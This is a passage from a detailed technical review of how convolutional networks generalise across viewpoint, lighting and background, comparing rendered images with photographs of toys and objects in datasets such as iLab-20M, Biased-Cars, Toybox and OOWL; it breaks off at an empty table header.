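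The later layers seem to discard much of this information. Readouts of all three factors were less accurate from fc7 than from pool5, although the two layers were about equally good for identifying the category. Bakry, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2015), in *Digging Deep into the layers of CNNs*, studied AlexNet on another set of turntable photographs, the RGB-D Object Dataset. According to Borji and colleagues, that study also found that the fully connected layers suppress differences between views.

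However, the suppression is only partial. Zhao, Chang and Itti (2016), in *Learning to Recognize Objects by Retaining other Factors of Variation*, trained AlexNet on iLab-20M and searched for the images whose fc7 outputs were most similar to those of a given photograph. In some of their examples, the closest matches were different toys in much the same pose. When the matches showed the same toy, its pose was also very similar.

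### The same layers on renders

Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, used renders to study a similar question in AlexNet. They measured how far a layer's output moves when one factor changes, compared with how far it moves when the object changes. They didn't train a readout.

Let f(r, m) be the output of a layer for 3D model m at rotation r. It can be split into four parts:

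f(r, m) = average + a(r) + b(m) + e(r, m)

Here a(r) is the typical shift at rotation r, averaged over all the models, and b(m) is the typical shift for model m, averaged over all the rotations. The last term, e(r, m), is whatever the other parts leave over, such as an effect of rotation that is peculiar to one model. Dividing the variance of each part by the total variance gives shares that add up to 100%. The supplementary material gives these shares for five categories. For AlexNet they are:

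| Category | Rotation, pool5 | Rotation, fc7 | 3D model, pool5 | 3D model, fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 36.0% | 26.8% | 19.7% | 32.3% |
| Sofas | 15.1% | 9.8% | 26.3% | 44.7% |
| Toilets | 13.7% | 6.9% | 33.9% | 54.2% |
| Beds | 10.9% | 6.9% | 30.9% | 49.3% |
| Chairs | 8.8% | 4.1% | 42.9% | 60.9% |

In every category, rotation accounts for less of the variance in fc7 than in pool5, and the choice of model accounts for more. This agrees with the photographs, where the viewpoint was also harder to read from fc7. But the shares depend on the set of models as well as the network. Chairs vary more in design than cars, which raises the model's share and lowers rotation's.

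Lighting had very little effect. The results for lighting cover two sets of renders and three networks, and its share never exceeds 1.7%.

This result is compatible with the perfect readout of lighting from the toy photographs, because a classifier can detect a factor that accounts for very little of the variance. Suppose a layer outputs 1,000 numbers that all vary equally, and that one of them depends only on the lamp while the other 999 depend on the object. Lighting then accounts for 0.1% of the variance, yet a classifier that uses that single number identifies the lamp every time.

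Borji and colleagues also plotted the pool5 outputs for 200 photographs of a single toy boat using t-SNE, a method that places similar outputs close together. The photographs formed eight clusters, one for each position of the plate, and the lighting conditions separated only within each cluster. Rotation therefore appears to change the output more than lighting does, as it did on the renders. This is weaker evidence than a variance share, because t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between clusters and the plot shows only one boat.

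The effect of background colour depended on what the network had learned to do. On renders of cars, it accounted for 31.3% of the variance in AlexNet's pool5 and 27.3% in fc7. In a network trained to recognise places instead of objects, the share rose from 42.3% in pool5 to 55.6% in fc7. That makes sense, since such a network has to classify the surroundings. But nobody has reproduced this result on iLab-20M, where the background sheets were chosen to suit the toys.

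Aubry and Russell also repeated their analysis on photographs from ETH-80, an older collection of objects photographed from many sides, and used different layers to search natural images for matching viewpoints. They concluded that the analysis of renders carries over to photographs. So for AlexNet, in both renders and photographs, viewpoint has a larger effect than lighting on the inner layers, and the effect of viewpoint shrinks towards the output. Neither study measured whether each factor changes the labels.

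### Which variation helps in training

In a second experiment, which tested recognition more directly, Borji and colleagues trained classifiers on AlexNet's fc7 outputs to tell toy boats from toy tanks, then tested them on 3,000 ImageNet photographs of real boats and tanks. Each training set contained 275 toy images in which only one factor varied. Accuracy on the real vehicles was highest when the camera angle varied, lower when the plate rotated, and lowest when the lighting changed.

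They also ran the reverse experiment, using 2,000 images in which every factor but one varied. Fixing the camera angle did the most harm, which agrees with the first version.

These results rank the factors by how useful their variation is in training, not by how sensitive a network is when they change at test time. If every boat in ImageNet had been photographed at noon, training on toys under different lamps would not improve accuracy on those boats, even if the classifier failed on every boat at dusk. The ranking therefore depends partly on what ImageNet photographs contain, and Borji and colleagues suggest using such tests to find out how a web collection varies. Measuring sensitivity would have required training on toys under one lamp and testing under another.

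The number of settings may also have influenced the ranking, since the camera had eleven and lighting only five.

Varying the object mattered more than varying the view. The researchers compared two ways of choosing between 12 and 10,000 training images. One picked images at random from all the toys and settings, and the other went through every setting of one toy before moving on to the next. Random picking gave better accuracy on the category and, to the researchers' surprise, on the factors too. This fits the result Alcorn and colleagues got with rendered images, where their network improved greatly on the 30 training objects but hardly at all on new ones.

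### Labels for pose and lighting

Later studies from the same laboratory kept the training images unchanged but gave the network more information about them. In *Improved Deep Learning of Object Category using Pose Information*, Zhao and Itti also trained AlexNet to predict which of 88 combinations of camera and rotation an image showed. They removed the part of the network that made this prediction before testing. Accuracy on toys that were not in the training images rose from 78.5% to 84.8%.

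Leksut, Zhao and Itti, in *Learning Visual Variation for Object Recognition*, compared pose labels with lighting labels. Most of their experiments use iLab-2M, a subset of 1.75 million images in which five cameras and six rotations give 30 poses, with one lighting condition and one focus setting. No toy appears in both the training and test images. For the comparison, they made a version with all five lighting conditions and trained AlexNet on it in four ways, each time combining the answers of five networks:

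| Labels used in training | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Category only | 80.5% | |
| Category and lighting | 83.9% | 3.4 |
| Category and pose | 86.8% | 6.2 |
| Category, lighting and pose | 87.3% | 6.8 |

Pose labels helped nearly twice as much as lighting labels, and adding lighting labels to pose labels gained only about half a point more. But pose labels also contain more information, because they distinguish 30 possibilities and lighting labels only five. The gains show which labels are useful, but it would be a stretch to read them as the amount of damage each factor does.

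The networks trained on category alone give a rough estimate of that damage for lighting. In runs with the same software, a single network averaged 80.4% on the version with one lighting condition and 79.0% on the version with five. The difference of about 1.5 points is close to the drop of two or three points that Ibrahim and colleagues found on renders when the light changed colour. But the networks had trained under every lamp used in the test, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliar lighting, which could be larger.

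The same study gives some support to the claim that varied training images help. With five poses in the test, AlexNet averaged 74.8% when each training toy appeared in only one pose and 82.4% when each appeared in four. The second training set was also four times as large, so part of the improvement may come from having more images.

Variation can also be uneven between categories. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the drops on renders were much larger when only half the categories were varied. *Pose Augmentation* starts with a similar imbalance in photographs, with six poses per toy in five categories and two in the other five. The researchers trained a second network to turn a photographed toy to a new angle and used it to generate the missing poses. Adding these images raised a ResNet-18 classifier's mean average precision, a score that combines accuracy across categories, by 9%. This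 gain is consistent with the imbalance having been harmful, but extra training images often help anyway, and *Pose Augmentation* does not directly test the shortcut that Ibrahim and colleagues described.

### The gap between toys and ordinary photographs

All of these comparisons treat photographs as a check on renders, but photographs of toys are unusual images in their own right. Borji and colleagues measured how unusual by training classifiers on AlexNet's fc7 outputs to distinguish boats, tanks, buses and trains. They trained on ImageNet photographs, on toy photographs or on a mixture, and tested each classifier on both collections:

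| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on toys |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 from ImageNet | 96.5% | 55.6% |
| 2,000 of toys | 66.9% | 96.9% |
| 1,000 of each | 94.4% | 93.9% |

Accuracy was about 96% or 97% when a classifier was trained and tested on the same collection. It fell by 41 points when a classifier trained on ImageNet was tested on the toys, and by 30 points when one trained on the toys was tested on ImageNet. Both results are well above the 25% expected from guessing. The losses are as large as many of the drops that rendered studies report for a change of pose, but rendering can't have caused them because all the images are photographs.

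Borji and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in texture and overall image statistics. The printed sheets and camera positions probably contribute too, since few people photograph real trains from directly above the track.

In the last row of the table, a classifier trained on both collections scored about 94% on each, so AlexNet's features can separate the four categories among both toys and real vehicles. The boundary that a classifier learns from only one kind of picture does not carry over to the other. Borji and colleagues regard mixing the collections as harmful because the mixed classifier scored two or three points below those trained only on the collection being tested, but those had seen twice as many images from that collection.

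Fine-tuning AlexNet on the toys did not reliably close the gap. It raised ImageNet-to-toy accuracy from 55.6% to 68.1% in the four-category test, but lowered it from 75% to 65% in the test with only boats and tanks. Toy-to-ImageNet accuracy fell in both tests.

Training on photographs of toy vehicles can help a network classify other photographs. Zhao and Itti trained AlexNet on ImageNet with only five photographs per category and measured how often the right label was among its top five answers. The network scored 1.5% when trained from scratch, 7.7% when first trained on iLab-20M, and 9.3% when that earlier training also used pose labels. With 40 photographs per category, the three scores were 25.9%, 28.8% and 31.6%.

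The gap matters most for a network trained only on ordinary photographs, because toys, like renders, can combine an unfamiliar look with an unusual angle. Training the network on toys and testing it on other toys avoids most of this problem, because the training and test images then look similar.

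## The same training experiment on rendered and photographed objects

Two studies ran the same training experiment on renders and on photographs of the iLab toys. Each version trained and tested networks on the same kind of image, so rendering shift can't explain a failure in either. If renders were misleading about how networks learn to handle new views, the results of the two versions should differ.

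Spandan Madan led *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, as well as the 2021 searches for small camera and lighting changes. Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2022) used the same design in *Three approaches to facilitate invariant neurons and generalization to out-of-distribution orientations*, added a lighting test and looked for ways to reduce the failures. Madan and three others worked on both papers, so the two studies are not independent.

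### A grid of categories and viewpoints

The researchers arrange their images in a grid with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. For the iLab photographs, the rows are bus, car, helicopter, monster truck, plane and tank, and the columns are six turntable positions. Each of the 36 cells contains many toys, photographed from five heights.

The researchers first set aside six cells, one in each row and column. These might include buses from the front and cars from the side. No network trains on these cells, and the main result is accuracy on them. The researchers choose the training cells from the other 30, taking the same number from each row and column so that every category and viewpoint appears equally often. They then repeat the experiment with more training cells. They call the share of the grid that appears in training "data diversity".

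The training set contains 70,000 photographs however many cells they come from. If the set grew with the number of cells, any improvement might come simply from having more pictures. The arithmetic for a grid of six by six is:

| Training cells per category | Training cells in all | Data diversity | Photographs per cell | What the viewpoint reveals about the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 17% | 11,667 | 2.58 bits |
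| 2 | 12 | 33% | 5,833 | 1.58 bits |
| 3 | 18 | 50% | 3,889 | 1.00 bit |
| 4 | 24 | 67% | 2,917 | 0.58 bits |
| 5 | 30 | 83% | 2,333 | 0.26 bits |

The last column follows from the design, although the study doesn't discuss it. If each viewpoint occurs with *k* of the six categories in training, knowing the viewpoint narrows the label from six possibilities to *k*, which provides log₂(6/*k*) bits of information about the label. With one cell per category, every bus appears from the same side, and no other vehicle appears from that side. A network could then label the toys by viewpoint alone, much as the network in Geirhos and colleagues' example told stars from moons by their position.

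This shortcut lowers accuracy on the held-out cells. If no bus appeared from the front in training, a front view is evidence against "bus". A network that relied only on viewpoint would get every held-out photograph wrong, whereas guessing would get one in six right. Adding training cells both shows each category from more sides and weakens the shortcut, and the experiment can't separate these effects. Sakai and colleagues write that a bias in orientation or lighting doesn't necessarily create a false association with the category, but a grid with missing cells always creates at least a weak one.

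None of the viewpoints is new to the network either. Its training data included front views of other vehicles, just not of buses. The rendered sweeps with tipped objects were a harder test because those poses were rare for every category.

### Rendered cars and photographed toys

For the rendered version, Madan's team created Biased-Cars, a set of 15,000 images of five car models in a computer-generated city. The cars vary in colour and distance, the sky and buildings change, and trees or pedestrians sometimes hide part of the car. The azimuth runs from 0° (the front of the car) to 90° (its side). The researchers divided this range into five bins of 18°, which gives a grid of 25 cells when combined with the five models. They used 3,400 images for training and 800 from the held-out cells for testing.

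On both the renders and the photographs, accuracy on the held-out combinations rose substantially as the training images covered more cells. Accuracy on new images of the trained combinations fell somewhat, presumably because each category became more varied while the number of images stayed the same. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar trade-off on their renders.

The networks had to name both the category and the viewpoint, and the main results combine the two accuracies into a geometric mean:

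score = √(category accuracy × viewpoint accuracy)

A network that got 81% of categories and 49% of viewpoints right would have a combined score of 63%. This score rose consistently with data diversity, but category and viewpoint accuracy did not always rise individually. The researchers attribute the irregularity to chance in which cells they held out. That is plausible, but it makes the evidence about recognition alone weaker than the combined curves suggest. An average over the held-out cells can also hide large differences between them. Networks may be as uneven as people, who recognise objects much better in some unfamiliar orientations than in others (Cooper, Boix and colleagues, 2021, *To Which Out-Of-Distribution Object Orientations Are DNNs Capable of Generalizing?*).

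Extra cells might help simply because a training set that covers more cells is more likely to include a view close to the held-out one, and a car at 17° looks much like the same car at 19°. To test this, the researchers started with the training cells closest to the held-out ones and then added increasingly distant ones. Accuracy on the held-out cells still rose.

The researchers also repeated the experiment on UIUC 3D, another collection of photographs, with eight categories and eight viewpoints. The trend was the same, but accuracy was low throughout. They attribute the low accuracy to the small training set of 1,700 images, although using all 4,500 available images didn't help much.

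So renders and photographs agree on the direction of the effect. Its size is hard to compare because the two versions of the experiment differ in much more than rendering. Networks trained on Biased-Cars have to distinguish individual car models, such as a Ford Thunderbird and a Mitsubishi Lancer, while networks trained on the toys have to distinguish broader categories, such as buses and planes, that each include many toys. The turntable positions are also at least 45° apart, so a held-out view of a toy is further from its nearest neighbouring view than a held-out view of a car is.

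The researchers enlarged each training set until accuracy on the held-out cells stopped improving, which took 3,400 renders but 70,000 photographs. They attribute the difference to the photographs being natural images, but the variety of toys and the wide spacing of the angles seem at least as likely to be the reason.

The difference in backgrounds probably favours the photographs. In Biased-Cars, the street behind a car is unrelated to its model, but the printed sheets under the iLab toys still indicate the category in the held-out cells.

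On Biased-Cars, the researchers also tested viewpoints that were new for every car, from the side round to the back. The networks again recognised the cars better after more varied training. This test is closer to the rendered sweeps, because the angles were unfamiliar for all the categories, but there was no equivalent test on photographs.

### Training one network or two

The experiment also compared a shared network, which learns both category and viewpoint, with two separate networks, one for each task. The shared network uses the same convolutional layers for both tasks and has separate layers only at the end, to produce the two answers.

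Separate networks did much better than a shared network on the held-out combinations, on both renders and photographs. This was true of ResNet-18 and four other convolutional designs. The researchers also built networks that split after the first, second or third block of layers. On both kinds of image, accuracy on the held-out combinations fell gradually as the two tasks shared more layers. The designs ranked in the same order on renders and photographs, which is stricter agreement than a common trend.

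On Biased-Cars, a pair of separate networks did substantially better than a shared network with eight times as many neurons, so the advantage of separate networks there doesn't come from having more neurons.

On the same toys, Zhao and Itti found instead that AlexNet became more accurate when it also learned to predict the pose, which in effect made it a shared network. Their test used new toys, but only combinations of category and pose that the network had seen in training. *When and how CNNs generalize* also tested networks on new images of familiar combinations, and there the shared networks did as well as the separate ones or slightly better. Pose labels therefore seem to help when the test resembles the training set and to hurt when the test shows a category in a pose that is new for that category.

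A shared network has to keep information about the viewpoint in order to output it, so that information is also available to the part that predicts the category, whereas a network trained only on the category can discard it. This is roughly the researchers' own explanation, and they looked for signs of it in the activity of individual neurons.

### Measuring what a neuron responds to

The measurements start from another grid. Let a(i, j) be a neuron's average activity for images of category i from viewpoint j, rescaled so that the lowest value in the grid is 0 and the highest is 1. The neuron's preferred category, i\*, is the row with the highest average. Let p be the average activity in that row and q the average over all the other rows. Then:

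selectivity to category = (p − q) / (p + q)

invariance to viewpoint = 1 − (highest a(i\*, j) − lowest a(i\*, j))

Exchanging rows and columns gives the neuron's selectivity to viewpoint and its invariance to category. If it is more selective to category than to viewpoint, it counts as a category neuron, and otherwise as a viewpoint neuron. For a category neuron, the specialization score is the geometric mean of the two measures above:

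specialization = √(selectivity to category × invariance to viewpoint)

For a viewpoint neuron, the formula uses selectivity to viewpoint and invariance to category.

Suppose that a neuron's activity for buses ranges from 0.7 to 1 depending on the viewpoint and averages 0.85, while its activity for everything else averages 0.15. Its selectivity is (0.85 − 0.15)/(0.85 + 0.15) = 0.7, its invariance is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and its specialization is also 0.7. A neuron that responds strongly to buses from the front and not at all to buses from behind may be just as selective, but its invariance and specialization are both 0.

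In the last convolutional layer, the median specialization score rose with data diversity and was higher in separate networks than in shared ones. This was true for both Biased-Cars and the iLab toys, and accuracy followed the same pattern. The match suggests that networks learn to handle new combinations in a similar way on renders and photographs, which accuracy alone couldn't show. On Biased-Cars, where the study reports the score's two components, invariance differed more between networks than selectivity did.

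The evidence is only a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge. The score is also based on the assumption that a useful neuron responds mainly to a single category. A network could recognise every bus through a combination of neurons that each respond to several types of vehicle, and still score poorly on specialization.

### A photographic test of lighting

Sakai and colleagues ran the grid experiment with ResNet-18 on three sets of objects and on handwritten digits in different positions. CarsCG-Orientations contains rendered cars, and iLab-Orientations contains the toy photographs. MiscGoods-Illuminations contains photographs of five physical goods under five controlled lighting conditions, taken with a robotic arm as part of a larger collection called DAISO-10. The columns of its grid are lighting conditions instead of viewpoints, so a held-out cell might contain a cup under a light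 that appeared in training only with other goods.

The researchers measured how much performance dropped from new images of the trained combinations to images of the held-out ones. They trained each network five times at low, medium and high data diversity.

With low diversity, the drops were very large, though their exact size is uncertain. The figure caption gives a range of 40 to almost 80 points, while the text of the 2021 preprint, *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*, gives 20 to 70. Even the lower range includes drops as large as those Ibrahim and colleagues found on renders after single-pose training. Drops this large can therefore also occur with photographs when the training images vary too little.

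With high diversity, the drop stayed above 10 points on the rendered cars and on MiscGoods-Illuminations, which consists entirely of photographs, but not on the photographed iLab toys. The toys' printed backgrounds are one possible reason for the difference. The sets also contain different objects, and one of them varies light instead of viewpoint, so the results can't show whether rendering itself affects the drop.

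The lighting result is more surprising, because the colour of the light mattered little in the rendered sweep by Ibrahim and colleagues. On the photographed goods, an unfamiliar combination of object and light lowered performance by more than 10 points, even after fairly varied training.

The training sets probably explain much of this. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their networks on objects in one standard light, so the lighting couldn't help identify any of them. In the grid, each light occurs with only some of the goods, so it gives evidence about the label. The AlexNet readouts showed that lighting is also easy to detect, so a network may well learn to use it as a shortcut.

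The study has no rendered copy of the five goods under the same lights, and its rendered cars vary only in orientation, so we can't tell whether renders would lead to the same drop. The photographs show that lighting can matter a great deal when it is tied to the category in training, but not whether the small drops in the rendered sweep were wrong.

### Three ways to reduce the drop

Sakai and colleagues also tested three changes to training that require no new images. The simplest is to train for longer. Researchers usually stop when accuracy on a validation set levels off, but the validation images normally come from the same combinations as the training images. On the photographed goods, accuracy on the held-out combinations kept rising long after accuracy on familiar ones had levelled off, so anyone relying only on the usual validation score would have stopped too early.

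The second change is to batch normalization, a step in many networks that rescales each neuron's activity using its recent average and spread. A setting called momentum controls how quickly this average and spread change from one batch of images to the next. On the rendered cars, accuracy on held-out combinations fluctuated during training, and adjusting the momentum made it steadier and higher.

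The third adds a penalty when two images of the same category produce different activity near the end of the network:

total loss = classification loss + λ × distance between the two patterns of activity

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, a bus seen from the front and a bus seen from the side should produce similar activity, and the invariance score measures this similarity. On the photographed goods at medium diversity, the penalty raised accuracy on held-out combinations of object and light by about 20 points.

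According to the study, each change improved accuracy substantially, by more than 20 points in some cases, and outperformed the best general-purpose methods for handling unfamiliar data. When a change made individual neurons more invariant, accuracy on the held-out combinations also improved in most trials. If longer training alone removes part of a drop, that part was not caused by a fixed limit of the network or by how the images were made. Rendered sweeps that train their own networks and stop at the usual point may therefore overstate the drop.

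### Rendered rooms and edited photographs

The networks in both grid studies were small, and Madan's team trained theirs from scratch to keep ImageNet's biases out of the results. A network already trained on a million web photographs might gain less from varied training. Madan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving generalization by mimicking the human visual diet*, used networks pre-trained on ImageNet and also removed the link between category and condition. They divided each factor into five sets of conditions, trained on one to four of them with the total number of images held constant, and tested on the fifth, which was new for every category.

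Their rendered images show 13 categories of indoor object in reconstructions of 1,288 real rooms. The photographic set, Semantic-iLab, uses the iLab toys, but only its viewpoints are real. The researchers imitated changes in lighting by altering the white balance of the photographs, and changes in material by using software to restyle the toy's surface. For ResNet-18, accuracy on the unseen set of conditions was:

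| Factor | Renders, one training set | Renders, four training sets | Semantic-iLab, one training set | Semantic-iLab, four training sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 85% | 94% | 93% | 100% |
| Material | 64% | 89% | 36% | 96% |
| Viewpoint | 63% | 73% | 46% | 75% |

Varied training helped in every case, even though the condition no longer predicted the category. The improvement in the grid studies is therefore unlikely to come only from a weaker shortcut. In his doctoral thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, Madan (2024) argues more broadly that the diversity of the training data matters, as well as its amount and the design of the network. These results support that claim for pre-trained networks too, though ResNet-18 is a small one.

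Only the viewpoint row compares renders with unaltered photographs. The gain from varied training was 10 points on renders and 29 on photographs (0.28 and 0.77 in probit units), so the effect has the same direction but a different size. The rendered conditions differ only in camera height, while the turntable photographs can also show different sides of a toy, so this comparison doesn't show that varied training helps more with photographs than with renders.

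The researchers suggest that networks did worse on Semantic-iLab because the edits to lighting and material were crude. That can't explain the low accuracy of 46% on new viewpoints, since those photographs needed no editing. Larger differences in angle seem a better explanation.

The lighting row supports the claim that light matters less than viewpoint, but changing the white balance tints the whole picture without moving the shadows. The material row is even harder to interpret, because in another test on the rendered rooms, training on restyled images prepared a network poorly for objects that really had new materials. The 96% on restyled toys may therefore mean only that the network learned to ignore the restyling.

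With both renders and photographs, a network also handled new conditions best when it had trained on variation in the same factor. Training on varied light, for example, was a poor substitute for training on varied viewpoints, and in most cases training on the wrong factor lowered scores by 10 points or more. Ordinary image augmentation, which crops, rotates or recolours the training pictures, didn't replace real variation either.

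Madan, Li and colleagues also claim that networks do much better when they can see an object's surroundings, but one of their main comparisons is unclear. A table gives ResNet's accuracy without surroundings as 85%, 64% and 63% for the three factors, supposedly after training on four sets of conditions. The text gives the same figures for training on one set, and 94%, 89% and 73% for training on four. With surroundings, the network scored 95%, 83% and 72%, which is much better than the figures in the table but no better overall than the text's figures for four sets. Blurring the surroundings did lower the accuracy of the researchers' own network, HDNet, by 4 to 11 points. Semantic-iLab can't be used to check any of this, because its toys aren't shown in a room.

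Their last experiment trained networks only on renders and tested them on photographs of the same rooms, taken from ScanNet, a collection of indoor video. The researchers chose rooms whose layout, shapes and camera positions the reconstruction had reproduced well. HDNet, which trained on varied renders and used each object's surroundings, recognised 69% of the objects in 350 clear photographs, compared with 51% for the best of the other methods. On a set of 700 photographs that included blurred and cluttered ones, HDNet scored 61% and an ordinary ResNet 35%.

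These rooms come closer to a matched set of renders and photographs than the cars and toys do. But the study doesn't report how the same networks score on renders of the 350 test views, so it is unclear how much of HDNet's 31% error rate comes from moving from renders to photographs and how much comes from objects it would also have missed in renders.

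## Toybox and OOWL: objects turned by hand or filmed from a drone

Turntable photographs don't show tipped objects, which gave networks the most trouble in the rendered tests. The Toybox clips do, but the main Toybox experiments test which training images are useful. OOWL's photographs show objects only from viewpoints around their sides, but researchers used them to measure how often ordinary ImageNet classifiers fail when a real camera moves.

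### Toys in front of a head-worn camera

Toybox has 30 objects in each of 12 categories: cups, mugs, spoons, balls, ducks, cats, horses, giraffes, cars, trucks, airplanes and helicopters. American children learn these nouns early, and Wang and colleagues chose them so that others could compare networks with infants. The person holding the object wore a camera shaped like a pair of sunglasses and filmed 12 clips of it:

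- six rotation clips, each with two full turns about one of three axes
- three translation clips, in which the object moves back and forth three times (sideways, vertically, or towards and away from the camera)
- one "hodgepodge" clip of free movement, mostly rotations
- two clips of about two seconds, one with the object and one without

The other clips last about 20 seconds. Wang, Ma and colleagues explain in *An Object Is More Than a Single Image* (2018) that the camera wearers followed recorded audio instructions to keep the speed steady. Two turns in 20 seconds is 36° per second, so a researcher can estimate the object's angle in any frame from the frame's time in the clip.

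The researchers controlled the other conditions much less. They filmed indoors against an off-white wall at various times of day, so the light differs between objects. The camera adjusted focus and exposure automatically, which Borji and colleagues had prevented in iLab-20M. The grip also varies, but the hands are unlikely to reveal an object's category, because the researchers limited how many objects of one category each camera wearer filmed.

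### More objects or more views

Wang and colleagues took an Inception-v3 network trained on ImageNet, retrained only its last layer on Toybox frames, and tested it on 1,200 ImageNet photographs of the same 12 categories. Random guessing would give an error rate of 91.7%.

| Toybox objects per category | Images per object | Images per category | Error rate on ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
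| 1 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 60.6% |
| 2 | about 550 | 1,100 | 52.0% |
| 30 | about 37 | 1,100 | 21.4% |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 33.0% |
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 27.5% |
| 12 | 40 | 480 | 24.8% |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 23.9% |

One picture of each of 12 mugs was far more useful than 1,100 pictures of a single mug. Going from one picture per object to 100 lowered the error rate by only nine points, and most of that drop came from the first ten pictures. Even the nine points may overstate the value of extra views, since the training set also became 100 times larger.

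But the test favours varied objects over varied views. ImageNet photographs mostly show things from their usual side, so having seen a mug upside down does little to help a network on this test. The network also learned its features from ImageNet, which includes eight of the 12 categories. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much varied views would help a network recognise tipped objects.

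### Neurons that follow a mug's handle

Wang and colleagues also showed the retrained network the clip of a mug making two turns about its vertical axis and recorded the activity of the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer. Some neurons stayed active throughout, some stayed inactive, and the activity of others rose and fell as the mug turned.

To find the last kind, the researchers used a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a signal repeats at each frequency. They looked for four cycles per clip, or two per turn, because the handle sticks out on each side of the mug once per turn. Some of these neurons were active when the handle was visible at the side, and others when it was in front of the mug or behind it. A cup without a handle looks much the same from every side and produced weaker oscillations.

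They then set neurons to zero, starting with the strongest oscillators, and measured the network's output for "mug" on ImageNet photographs of mugs. The output fell much faster than when they silenced neurons at random. For "car", the order made almost no difference. Silencing the top 20 or so neurons lowered the network's confidence in "mug" and slightly raised its confidence in "cup", which fits the idea that these neurons detect the handle.

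Random silencing is a weak control because a neuron picked at random may never respond to mugs, whereas one whose activation varies strongly as a mug turns must respond to them. Still, the result is a useful counterexample to the idea that good recognition requires neurons that respond the same way from every viewpoint. A handle detector would score poorly on the invariance measure used in the grid experiments, but it helps the network tell a mug from a cup.

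### Learning that two views show one object

A network can also learn from Toybox without category labels. In the main experiment of *A Computational Account Of Self-Supervised Visual Learning From Egocentric Object Play*, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch learned to give similar outputs to two frames of the same object. The method, SimCLR, processes many pairs of images at once. For a pair with outputs *a* and *b*, the loss is:

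loss = −log [ exp(*a*·*b*/τ) / Σₖ exp(*a*·*k*/τ) ]

The sum runs over the outputs *k* for every other image in the batch, including *b*. The loss is small when *a* is much closer to *b* than to the rest, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near outputs from far ones.

SimCLR normally makes each pair from a single image by cropping and recolouring it in two ways. The researchers compared this with pairs of different frames, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting features and tested it on toys that the network had not seen:

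| Source of each pair | Accuracy on new toys |
|---|---|
| One frame, altered twice | 46.5% |
| Two frames from one clip | 73.8% |
| Two frames from any clips of one object | 71.9% |
| Two frames from any objects of one category | 69.1% |
| No pairs, ordinary training with labels | 73.6% |

Real changes of view added 27 points to the score from cropping and recolouring, and raised the network to the level of one trained on labels. The smaller differences in the table mean little, because the test used only three toys per category.

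The two views did not have to be far apart. In a version with more frames per second, pairs 0.67 seconds apart gave 74.1% and pairs 3.33 seconds apart gave 75.7%. The researchers report that the shorter gap averaged 12°, but two turns in 20 seconds would make it about 24°. Small gaps may be enough because drawing each view toward the next also draws the first and last views together.

The features learned from toys also helped classify ordinary photographs. The researchers collected photographs of the 12 categories from ImageNet and another web collection and trained a new linear classifier on 1,600 per category. Accuracy was 49.5% with features from single-frame pairs and 60.4% with features from same-clip pairs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small web photographs in 100 mostly unrelated categories, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 34.4%. In both tests, the final classifier still needed labelled photographs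 for training.

Sanyal (2024) reports in *Learning from an Infant's Visual Experience* that the network lost information about the geometry of individual objects as it learned to treat the views as equivalent.

Moving a network from images of handled objects to ordinary photographs is harder when the photographs have no labels. In *How Infant-Like, Embodied Visual Experiences Can Support Generalization to In-The-Wild Images*, Sanyal, Michelson and Kunda (2025) studied the shift from a few objects seen from many sides to many objects seen from few. Two standard methods for adapting a network to unlabelled images performed poorly, and a new loss function improved the results. In *On the Role of Pretraining in Domain Adaptation*, the same researchers found that the success of one adaptation method depended heavily on the network's earlier training. The method did notably worse when that training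 contained no information about the categories in the target photographs. The 21.4% error rate in the first Toybox experiment may likewise depend heavily on pretraining with ImageNet.

All these results concern training. The Toybox experiments used Inception-v3 and ResNet-18 and didn't compare accuracy on upright and tipped toys, so they don't show whether a large pretrained model such as CLIP would recognise a toy giraffe on its back. To find out, someone would have to run the model on the rotation clips and compare its accuracy at different angles, while checking how much of the toy the hand covers at each angle.

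### A drone in place of a turntable

For OOWL, Leung, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *OOWL500*, programmed a $200 drone to circle an object and stop every 45°. At each of the eight stops it hovered and took 30 pictures. With 20 objects in each of 25 categories, that makes:

25 categories × 20 objects × 8 views × 30 pictures = 120,000 images

Green screens surrounded the object and six ceiling lamps lit it evenly, which kept the background and light nearly constant. The drone moved as it hovered, so the object's position in the frame, the blur, the exposure and the noise vary from picture to picture. The researchers call this camera shake. According to the project page, *Drone Flight Dataset for Neural Network Classification Robustness*, they also photographed the objects in real-world locations.

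Leung and colleagues took three networks pre-trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG and ResNet) and fine-tuned them on ImageNet photographs of the 23 categories that the two collections share. They also asked people to label the pictures, taking the majority answer of three:

| | ImageNet photographs | Drone photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Networks, average | 79% | 33% |
| People | 88% | 87% |

People did equally well on both, so accidental viewpoints can't explain much of the networks' 46-point drop. Other viewpoint changes could still explain it, but the drone pictures are also blurrier and coarser than most web photographs, and they lack the kitchens and desks that might help a network guess the object.

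### Errors after a small or large change

In *Catastrophic Child's Play*, Ho, Leung and colleagues (2019) tested pairs of drone photographs to separate the effect of camera shake from that of viewpoint. The first photograph in each pair showed the object from the front. The second was taken either at the same drone stop, so that the two differed only by camera shake, or at another stop, which also changed the view by at least 45°.

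Ho and colleagues first tested the pairs on people, who saw one photograph for 750 milliseconds, counted coloured dots as a distraction, and then saw the other photograph for 750 milliseconds. People said that both showed the same object in 91.6% of the camera-shake pairs and 81.5% of the pairs with a new view. The main test used only those pairs. This should remove most accidental viewpoints, although a person can match a red telephone by its colour without being able to name it.

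The table below gives error rates on the second photograph, averaged over AlexNet, ResNet-34 and VGG-16. The drone photographs used in training show other objects from the same categories.

| Training images | Error after camera shake | Error after a new view | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
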